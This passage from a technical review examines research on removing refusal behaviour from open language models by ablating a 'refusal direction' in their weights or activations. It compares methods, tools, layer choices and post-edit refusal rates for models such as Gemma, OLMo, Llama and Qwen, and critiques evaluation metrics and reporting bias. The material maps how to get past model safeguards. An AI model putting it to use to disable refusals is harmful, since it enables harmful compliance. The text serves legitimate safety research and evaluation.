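Here $\mathrm{rms}(u)$ is the root mean square of the coordinates of $u$, $\gamma$ is the list of gains, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Unequal gains change the direction of the output. Suppose the refusal direction is (0.71, 0.71) and an edited component produces the perpendicular vector $u = (1, -1)$. If the gains are 2 and 1, the component adds (2, −1) to the stream, which has a projection of 0.71 on the refusal direction, so the gains have partly undone the edit.

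The same weight edit is therefore complete in a model without this normalisation step but incomplete in Gemma 2. The refusals that remain there could look like evidence of a more robust refusal mechanism, although they may partly result from where the model normalises.

To test the effect of the leak, Young used a version of MPOA that accounts for the gains. Refusal fell further in all four models of this type.

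| Model | Change in refusal rate, corrected against uncorrected edit | Change in mean capability, corrected edit against the unedited model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | −4.2 points | No benchmark changed by more than 8 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | −19.9 points | −21.4 points |
| OLMo 2 32B | −3.1 points | −8.1 points |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −7.5 points | No benchmark changed by more than 8 points |

Most of Gemma 4's capability loss must come from the correction, even though the two columns use different baselines. None of Young's 42 main edited models, which include the uncorrected Gemma 4 edit, lost more than 4.2 points of mean capability, so the correction accounts for at least 17 of the 21.4 points.

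Mean capability is the average of five benchmarks, and the losses were very uneven. Gemma 4 lost 53.0 points on HumanEval, solving 87 fewer of its 164 programming tasks. It also lost 33.6 points on MBPP, another programming test, 10.4 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 9.7 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Since the average fell by 21.4 points, the score on the fifth benchmark, GSM8K, must have changed by less than a point, so a researcher who used only GSM8K would have missed the damage.

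The correction also changes how the two Gemma generations compare. Uncorrected MPOA left refusal rates of 45.2% in Gemma 2 and 40.4% in Gemma 4, while the corrected edit left 41.0% and 20.5%. It is unclear how much of Gemma 4's lower refusal rate is a side effect of the damage reflected in its capability scores, so the refusal rates alone don't establish that the leak had been hiding how easily refusal can be removed from Gemma 4.

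Young ran each corrected search only once and did not correct the other direction-based methods. Young also verified the correction only in the weights, without measuring how much of the refusal direction remained in the residual stream while the models ran.

### First tokens and whole answers

The corrected Gemma 4 edit had passed a coherence check. Young selected edits only if their first-token KL divergence on 100 harmless prompts was at most 0.1, the same limit that Arditi and colleagues used to filter directions. The two edits that reduced capability the most both met this limit.

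Suppose an edit leaves the first token unchanged but gives the model a 0.5% chance of a serious mistake at every later token. A one-token answer is unaffected. A 20-token answer still has about a 90% chance of avoiding a serious mistake, but a 200-token program has only about a 37% chance. The first-token divergence is zero in all three cases.

Young also measured divergence over whole answers. The original model answered 350 harmless held-out prompts, and Young compared the probabilities that the original and edited models gave to each token of those answers:

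$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p_{\text{orig}}(t_i) - \log p_{\text{edit}}(t_i)\right].$$

This is the increase in cross-entropy loss on the original model's own text, essentially the third of Arditi and colleagues' loss checks.

Across 56 edited models, those with greater divergence over whole answers tended to lose more capability. The rank correlation between this divergence and the change in capability was −0.48 (95% interval −0.66 to −0.24). First-token KL showed no clear relationship with the change in capability, with a rank correlation of −0.03 (95% interval −0.29 to 0.24).

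The first result shows that, among edits that pass the limit, a lower first-token KL doesn't indicate a less damaged model. First-token KL could still be useful, because the selection rule had already excluded edits with high values, and a correlation is hard to detect in a narrow range. Divergence over whole answers can't replace capability tests either, since a correlation of −0.48 is only moderate.

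*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four tools that remove refusal and measured capability in three models before and after the edit. The table shows the results for Heretic, one of the four tools.

| Model | First-token KL | Change on GSM8K | Average change on three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.043 | −4.47 points | −1.73 points |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.248 | −18.81 points | −7.30 points |
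| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.317 | −0.15 points | −0.12 points |

Mistral had the highest divergence and the smallest loss, and DeepSeek lost more despite having the lowest divergence. Three models with one run each are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a model with higher divergence can have a smaller loss.

The choice of tool mattered as much as the choice of model. With another tool, DECCP, Yi's GSM8K score rose by 1.51 points, which is within the margin of error. Researchers who used only Heretic would conclude that removing refusal severely damages mathematics in Yi but not in Mistral, while those who used only DECCP would see no clear damage in either. However, Young's 2025 comparison doesn't report how much refusal remained after DECCP, so DECCP may have done less damage because it was a weaker edit.

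The 2025 comparison concludes that mathematical reasoning is the ability most sensitive to these edits and suggests that it may share internal representations with refusal. Gemma 4 was a later exception, as its mathematics score hardly changed while its programming scores collapsed. Researchers can't know in advance which abilities an edit will damage, and an average score can hide a large loss on one benchmark. For example, arbitrary-rank ablation lowered OLMo 2 32B's MBPP score by 13.2 points but its average score by at most 4.2.

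### Compliance without competence

General benchmarks contain questions that the model would have answered before the edit, so they don't show whether the edited model gives useful answers to the requests it used to refuse. Arditi and colleagues raise this concern about jailbreaks (methods of getting around a model's refusals), citing the StrongREJECT paper by Souly and colleagues (2024). A jailbreak may also lower the quality of the model's answers.

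Counting refusal phrases doesn't show whether the other answers are harmful. Arditi and colleagues partly addressed this by also using Llama Guard 2, a judge model that labels text as safe or unsafe. After ablation, Llama 3 8B refused 1% of the time, but Llama Guard labelled 15% of its answers safe, so at least 14% were neither refusals nor harmful. In one example, Gemma 7B agreed to give instructions for a weapon but listed harmless household ingredients.

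A model may give a useless answer of this kind because the edit damaged it or because it never knew the answer. Researchers can't compare the answer with the unedited model's, because the unedited model refuses. One solution is to train a model to refuse questions on a harmless topic, where its accuracy is easy to check. Young's 2026 study cites an experiment of this kind in which jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 92%. That figure is the worst case and concerns jailbreaks generally, so it doesn't establish how much a weight edit would reduce accuracy.

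Young cites two results closer to the edits discussed here. In one, removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but the model's score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In the other, edited code models agreed to insert security flaws into programs, but model size limited how often they succeeded.

When models are compared, a score that counts only competent harmful answers can make a difference in knowledge look like a difference in how well refusal withstands an edit. Suppose an edit removes all refusals from a small model and a large one, and the small model can answer 30% of the requests competently and the large one 70%. They would score 30% and 70%, although neither model refuses any of the requests.

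Using harmful prompts from a benchmark that measures answer quality doesn't by itself show that an edited model gives useful answers. Young's test set includes 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, but the main outcome is WildGuard's refusal label, which doesn't measure how good an answer is. Young's separate check for degenerate text flagged at most 0.6% of the answers from any of the original or main edited models. Gibberish is therefore a minor problem in those models, but fluent, useless answers could still be common.

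### Limits that are too loose or too strict

The results for Gemma 4 31B show what happens when researchers rely on refusal rates and first-token KL alone.

| Version of Gemma 4 31B | Refusal rate | First-token KL within the limit of 0.1? | Change in mean capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3% | | |
| MPOA | 40.4% | Yes | Loss of at most 4.2 points |
| Corrected MPOA | 20.5% | Yes | −21.4 points |
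| Arbitrary-rank ablation | 0.6% | No (0.107) | Loss of at most 4.2 points |

By these two measures, corrected MPOA is the best edit that passes, even though it lowered the model's HumanEval score by more than 50 percentage points. A strict reader would also reject arbitrary-rank ablation, which removed almost all refusals and did much less damage. Its divergence was within the limit during the search, but rose above it, to 0.107, when Young rebuilt the model on different hardware.

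In the 2025 comparison, a limit of 0.1 would have excluded the Mistral edit, even though it hardly changed the benchmark scores. The search would then have had to choose another edit, which might have left more refusals, and Mistral might have looked harder to edit than DeepSeek for this reason alone.

Edits published by other people also suggest that Young's limits were strict for some models. One public version of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4% of the harmful prompts, against 14.0% for the best of Young's edits. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. The public versions that did better differed more from the originals over whole answers (0.085 to 0.151, against 0.042 to 0.060), but their mean capability stayed within one point. The other developers may also have searched for longer or used different methods, so the KL limit may not explain the whole gap. But the refusals that remained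 in Young's versions don't show how much these models would still refuse after a stronger edit.

The same limit can also restrict some methods more than others. In the main part of Young's study, it prevented the search from choosing an edit with fewer refusals in all eight runs of arbitrary-rank ablation, but in only 15 of the 24 runs with direction-based methods. Changing the limit would therefore affect the methods unequally. On the search prompts, a different limit reversed which type of method coped better with the newer model in three of the four main families. Reporting refusal and capability at several limits would let readers see whether a difference between two models depends on the researchers' choice of limit.

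## Models on which the procedure fails

If a model still refuses after researchers ablate its refusal direction, the cause may be the model itself or only the way they carried out the ablation. There are at least four possible explanations, each of which researchers can check with a different test.

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| One direction controls refusal, but difference-in-means returned a different one | Search for a direction by gradient descent |
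| The edit left part of the direction in the residual stream | Measure the direction while the edited model runs |
| A limit on damage excluded the edits that would have worked | Repeat the search with looser limits |
| Refusal depends on more than one direction | Compare one direction with several, tuning both equally |

Only a dependence on several directions would be a finding about how the model refuses.

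Young cites two cases in which the estimate of the direction seems to be at fault. One is a defence that plants decoy directions in a model to mislead the extraction, which cut the success rate of an automatic edit on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. The other is Gemma 3, where practitioners attribute the failure of difference-in-means to a few coordinates with very large values. If such a coordinate differs by 20 between the harmful and harmless means, while the refusal coordinate differs by 2, the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to the refusal coordinate. On a prompt where the large coordinate is zero, ablation then removes just 1% of the refusal component. Large coordinates may not explain every failure in the family. Both Gemma models in Young's study have them, but the difference-in-means edit failed completely only on Gemma 4 31B.

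### An informal study of small models

*Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat* is part of an informal, web-published study of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. The author had a DeepSeek model write 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that match in subject and wording but differ in intent. In one pair, the harmful prompt is about how to get prohibited items through airport security, and the harmless one is about how security staff detect them.

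The author computed a direction at the final token of every layer, removed it from the residual stream while the model answered harmful prompts, and had a judge model rate each answer's compliance and coherence as 0, 0.5 or 1. In Qwen 1.8B, removing one direction was enough. Strength in the table is the share of the component that the edit removes, so 1 means full ablation.

| Extraction in Qwen 1.8B | Layer | Strength | Mean compliance | Mean coherence |
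|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt at a time | 15 | 0.75 | 0.912 | 0.956 |
| One prompt at a time | 14 | 0.75 | 0.906 | 0.948 |
| One prompt at a time | 14 | 1.00 | 0.894 | 0.968 |
| Batched, with padding | 15 | 1.00 | 0.896 | 0.969 |
| Batched, with padding | 16 | 1.25 | 0.855 | 0.945 |
| Batched, with padding | 15 | 1.25 | 0.851 | 0.957 |
| Randomly paired prompts | 14 | 1.00 | 0.896 | 0.948 |
| Randomly paired prompts | 15 | 1.00 | 0.884 | 0.938 |
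| Randomly paired prompts | 13 | 1.00 | 0.858 | 0.915 |

The batched rows show the effect of padding, which papers rarely discuss. Researchers often process prompts in batches and add padding tokens to the shorter ones, which can shift the activations at the final token. In Qwen, directions extracted with and without padding had cosine similarities above 0.95 in layers 1 to 6 and above 0.98 from layer 15 onwards, but only 0.69 to 0.81 in layers 7 to 10. This hardly matters for Qwen, because its best directions come from layers 14 to 16. The author did not repeat the test on Llama 3.1 8B, whose best layers were 8 to 11 of 32, at about the same relative depth as the layers where similarity dropped in Qwen.

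The comparison with randomly paired prompts is harder to interpret. A difference in means doesn't depend on how the researcher pairs harmful and harmless prompts, because the averages stay the same. If the author only shuffled the existing pairs, the direction could not have changed, and the small differences in the table are noise. If the author used new harmless prompts, the test shows that Qwen's direction is fairly insensitive to a topic mismatch.

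The matched prompts yielded a refusal direction that raised mean compliance to 0.91, whereas Petrov claims that topic matching yields no working direction. Petrov tested a different Qwen model with a more complicated extraction method, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but matching topics evidently doesn't always cause the failure that Petrov found.

The author also made some of these edits permanent in the weights. The average score on seven benchmarks fell only from 0.518 to between 0.504 and 0.515, so the edits achieved high compliance without breaking the model.

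### Two Llama models, two verdicts

*Refusal Representation in LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct* applies the same method to a smaller Llama model, and *Refusal Structure Across Models* applies it to Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives mean compliance, then mean coherence.

| Layer | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B, more extreme extraction prompts | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.094 / 0.974 | 0.124 / 0.964 | |
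| 8 | 0.150 / 0.975 | 0.125 / 0.985 | 0.100 / 0.950 |
| 9 | 0.210 / 0.955 | 0.265 / 0.960 | 0.795 / 0.965 |
| 10 | 0.140 / 0.985 | 0.130 / 0.970 | 0.335 / 0.950 |
| 11 | | | 0.570 / 0.970 |
| 12 | | | 0.300 / 0.940 |
| 13 | 0.105 / 0.940 | | |
| 14 | 0.110 / 0.935 | 0.055 / 0.935 | |
| 15 | | 0.066 / 0.930 | |

Llama 3.2 1B remained coherent throughout, so damage from the edits does not explain why it still refused most requests. It sometimes answered requests about theft or evasion but usually refused requests about murder or explosives. The author suspected that the original extraction prompts were too mild and repeated the extraction with more extreme ones. Compliance at layer 9 rose from 0.210 to 0.265, but this increase may be within the noise of 100 test prompts and a judge model.

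On a scale with half points, an average compliance of 0.21 can come from 21 full answers and 79 refusals or from 42 partial answers and 58 refusals. The author takes it to mean that the model still refused nearly 80% of the prompts, but many of the answers mixed warnings with guidance, so the refusal rate may be lower. The procedure failed on this model by either count, since Qwen scored above 0.9 on the same scale, but the failure is less clear-cut than the author suggests.

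The author combined directions from layers 7 to 10 into a subspace and ablated all of it, which raised compliance somewhat, to about 36%. Adding the directions from layers 13 to 15 raised it little further. The author concludes that refusal in this model occupies a low-dimensional subspace, and that ablation weakens a first line of polite refusals but doesn't reach a deeper constraint on extreme requests.

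This is plausible, but the author used only difference-in-means at the final token. A gradient search might find a single direction that works much better, as it did in Gemma 2 9B. Until someone tries it, the result shows only that this procedure failed.

The result for Llama 3.1 8B depends heavily on which layer is tested. The author counts it among the models for which one direction is sufficient because of the result at layer 9. If only layer 10 or layer 12 had been tested, the model would have looked mostly resistant. Another informal study, described earlier, found that layer 12 worked best in this model and reported 97% attack success there, compared with a compliance of 0.30 here. The two studies used different prompts and scoring and may count layers differently, so it is impossible to tell which difference produced the gap.

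The separation between harmful and harmless prompts was also a poor guide to the best layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, the author measured separation by *Cohen's d*, the distance between the two group means divided by the spread within the groups. It was highest at layer 15, at 6.84, compared with 6.05 at layer 9. But in the run with extreme prompts, the direction from layer 15 reached a compliance of only 0.066, a quarter of what layer 9 achieved, which made layer 15 one of the worst layers to ablate.

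### Conflicting reports on Gemma 2

Young cites conflicting reports on Gemma 2. Siu and colleagues' COSMIC paper and *Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) report that single-direction edits did little, but *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) reports that a rank-one edit, which removes one direction, was enough on the 9B model.

| | Siu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Nakamura |
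|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 9B and 27B | 9B | 9B |
| Source of the direction | Harmful minus harmless prompts, with a search over layers and tokens | Harmful minus harmless prompts, or the main axes of variation, at one layer | Chat model minus base model, on harmful prompts |
| Layers edited | All, with plain ablation | One | A band from 45% to 70% of the depth |
| Scoring | Attack success | Refusals on 100 AdvBench prompts | 15 refusal keywords on 100 prompts |
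| Check for damage | Limit on first-token KL divergence | Comparison with a random direction | Comparison with a random subspace |
| Result | 27B: 0%; 9B: about 46%, or 78% with an affine edit | No marked decrease in refusals | Refusals fell from 99% to between 0% and 6% |

Siu and colleagues' affine edit worked on most prompts in Gemma 2 9B, so the failure they report is mainly on the 27B model. Describing the result only as a failure on "Gemma 2" hides this difference.

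Lee and colleagues tested six models and report a marked decrease in refusals for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, SOLAR 10.7B and Mistral 7B v0.2, but not for Gemma 2 9B or Mistral 7B v0.3. They ablated each direction only at the layer where harmful and harmless prompts separated most. The results for Llama 3.2 1B suggest that choosing a layer this way is risky. Ablating at a single layer is also a much weaker intervention than ablating at every layer, because later layers can write the direction back into the residual stream.

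Lee and colleagues count a decrease in refusals as marked only if the 95% intervals for the refusal rates before and after the edit do not overlap. With 100 prompts, a model that refuses 99% of the time meets this criterion if its rate drops 9 percentage points, to 90%, while a model that starts at 50% has to drop 20 points, to 30%.

Nakamura ran the base and chat versions of each model on the same harmful prompts with the same chat template, subtracted the base activations from the chat activations, and used the main directions of the difference instead of the usual refusal direction. In Gemma, the first of these directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.39 to the usual one. Nakamura explains that it mostly captures a shift that also appears on harmless prompts, so it isn't specific to safety. Subtracting that shift gave a direction much closer to the usual one (0.86), but the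 ablation test used the uncorrected directions.

Removing the first direction from Gemma may therefore have undone part of its general training as a chat model. The edited model might then stop writing "I cannot" even if it could no longer answer requests, and a keyword count would still treat this as success. Removing a random subspace left refusal intact, which shows that the choice of direction matters but not that the edited model still wrote sensible answers. Nakamura found that the keywords agreed completely with a judge model on Llama, but the same check would have been more valuable on Gemma.

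The two studies of the 9B model rank it differently against Llama 3.1 8B. Lee and colleagues found that Llama responded to ablation and Gemma did not. Nakamura found that removing three directions eliminated refusals in Gemma but lowered them only from 97% to 80% in Llama. When only the first direction was removed, Llama still refused 84% of the time, which would be a marked decrease by Lee and colleagues' criterion, although most readers would call it a failure.

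*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* found that ordinary difference-in-means directions worked on Gemma 2 9B, so the single-direction procedure doesn't seem to fail on that model in general. However, the study's looser KL limit may have let through directions that a stricter search would have rejected.

The evidence for resistance is better for Gemma 2 27B. Young's difference-in-means edit lowered its refusal rate only from 88.3% to 73.8%, and an edit based on a self-organising map left it at 65.2%. Arbitrary-rank ablation lowered it to 26.6% within the same limit on divergence. But Young edited the weights, and output normalisation makes such edits incomplete in this model. The limit also stopped the search from choosing direction-based edits that left fewer refusals. Whether one direction would be enough without these two problems is an open question.

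### Failures that come from training

Researchers can show that a failure comes from the model rather than the procedure by changing only the model's training and then applying the same edit. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) does this with OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The hypothesis is that single-direction ablation works because models learn to refuse from answers that nearly all begin the same way.

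During training, each example changes the activations so as to make the first token of its target answer more likely. If every refusal begins with "I", all examples push the activations in much the same direction. If refusals begin in many ways, the pushes should spread out. Labunets measures the spread by *stable rank*. For a matrix $M$ with one row per example and singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, it is

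$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank of a matrix equals 1 if all its rows lie along one direction and grows as they spread over more. For the matrix that records only the first token of each refusal, Labunets proves that the stable rank is $1/f$, where $f$ is the share of the most common first token. It is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with "I", and 16 if sixteen first tokens are equally common. The activations at which the model refuses need not show the same spread, because the model processes signals through many layers, so Labunets measured them separately.

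In the main experiment, Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. Only the wording of the refusals differed between sets. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the time. With more varied openings, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank, and ablating the difference-in-means direction removed fewer refusals. WildGuard scored the answers, so the result doesn't depend on a list of refusal phrases.

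This is good evidence that training can make single-direction ablation less effective, at least in one small model with refusals on a harmless topic. It is weaker evidence that stable rank is the reason. Labunets also compared released checkpoints of the same model from successive stages of training. Ablation removed far fewer refusals after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, than after the later stages, although the refusal directions were closely aligned and their stable ranks largely overlapped. Something other than rank must account for that difference, but the comparison can't identify it because the checkpoints differ in both training data and objectives.

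Another test kept the model fixed and compared groups of 80 harmful prompts whose reference refusals in the dataset had more or less varied openings. Ablation again had a smaller effect for the groups with more varied openings, though the difference in refusal rates was slight. The groups also contained different prompts, so the subjects of the prompts could have contributed to the difference.

Labunets did not test ablation of several directions and considers varied openings alone unlikely to be a complete defence. Young mentions the mechanism as one candidate explanation for why the newer OLMo model resists direction-based edits, but did not measure rank. Varied openings could also make the standard procedure fail by making the refusal metric less accurate, because it relies on a short list of first tokens. A study that selects its direction with this metric couldn't tell whether refusal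 had spread over more directions or the search had failed to detect it.

A wider survey of 24 open models had similar results. In Young's summary, *Not All Refusals Are Equal* found that susceptibility to one ablation pipeline depended on the individual model rather than its size. The best predictors were the method of safety training and the architecture. Using one pipeline makes the models easier to compare, but the pipeline may not suit them all equally well. The measured drop in refusals also depended heavily on the rule for choosing layers, so some of the differences between models may reflect how well the rule suited each one. The effects of safety training and architecture are also hard to separate with 24 models, because each developer tends to have its own version of both.

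Experiments with defences support the view that resistance depends partly on training, but they also show that it depends heavily on the attack. According to Young, fine-tuning models on longer refusals limited the drop in refusals after ablation to at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in the original models. In another study, Llama 3.1 8B models with defences against harmful fine-tuning seemed vulnerable to an attacker who could try 96 single-layer ablations and keep the best one. The attack succeeded 79–98% of the time, compared with 99% without a defence. A single failed attempt on such a model would be weak evidence that it could resist a longer search.

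### When failures go unreported

If researchers publish their successes more readily than their failures, readers will think that a method works more often than it does. Suppose that a method succeeds on a share $p$ of models, and that researchers report every success but only a share $q$ of the failures. The success rate that readers see is

$$\frac{p}{p + q(1-p)}.$$

For a method that succeeds on 12 of 20 models, the true rate is 60%.

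| Failures reported | Models that readers see | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 20 | 60% |
| Half (4) | 16 | 75% |
| A quarter (2) | 14 | 86% |
| None | 12 | 100% |

Failures can go unreported without anyone intending to hide them. If the search finds no acceptable direction in a model, there is no layer to list and no edited model to test, so the model may be left out of the results. A practitioner who shares edited models online has little reason to upload one that still refuses. Several of the studies discussed here reported their failures. Siu and colleagues listed Gemma 2 27B with no direction under the token-based rule, Young published the failed edit of Gemma 4 31B, and the informal study included the two small Llama models that didn't fit the single-direction account.

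Readers can also lose track of how many models support a claim, even when a paper reports all of them. Lee and colleagues studied 21 models but tested ablation on six, of which four responded. They state this clearly, but someone who remembers only that ablation worked "in a study of 21 models" will overestimate how many models it worked on.

Even a complete record of successes leaves room for failures. Arditi and colleagues' procedure worked on all thirteen of their models, and nothing in their paper suggests that they left any out. If the thirteen were independent draws from all chat models, and the procedure failed on a share $f$ of chat models, the probability of thirteen successes would be $(1-f)^{13}$. This falls to 5% when

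$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21.$$

Thirteen successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 21%. But the thirteen models are not independent, because several are the same design in different sizes. If each of the five families counts once, the limit rises to $1 - 0.05^{1/5}$, or 45%. Showing that the failure rate is below 5% at the same confidence would take 59 independent successes in a row, which is probably more than the number of unrelated chat models anyone has tested.

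The calculation also assumes a random sample, but the thirteen models were not chosen at random. They were open models available at the time, and neither Gemma 2 nor Llama 3.2 was among them. The limits of 21% and 45% therefore cannot be extended to models released later.

Arditi and colleagues made an existence claim, which needs no random sample. A failure on a fourteenth model would not make it less true. The claim is only as strong as the evidence for each example, however the researchers chose the models.

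The choice of models matters for the claims that later authors often base on the result. A claim that the procedure works on most chat models is an estimate of a rate, so it needs a representative sample of those models and a count of the failures. A claim that newer models resist it more, or that one company's models resist it more than another's, needs both for each group. One well-tested counterexample is enough to refute a claim that it works on every model. Llama 3.2 1B might be such a counterexample, but the informal study didn't test it thoroughly enough to tell.

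A single published success is also weak evidence of how often a search succeeds on one model. Young notes that a public model card reports no refusals on 100 prompts for an arbitrary-rank edit of Qwen3.8 27B. Young ran the same method twice with the same default settings and counted 59 and 63 refusals. The difference between the model card and Young's runs could come from the hardware, the software or chance in the search.

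Finally, the number of failures depends on what researchers count as a failure. The informal study reports peak compliance of about 96% for Qwen3 1.7B, 90% for both Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B, 80% for Llama 3.1 8B, 39% for Phi-3 mini, 21% for Llama 3.2 1B and 15% for Llama 3.2 3B. The author considers one direction sufficient in the first four. With a success threshold of 85%, the method would have worked on three of the seven models, and with a threshold of 30%, on five. If we accept the author's count of four, seven models are still too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from 18% to 90%. Researchers who fix the threshold before they see the results and report the peak for every model they tried let readers apply a different threshold.
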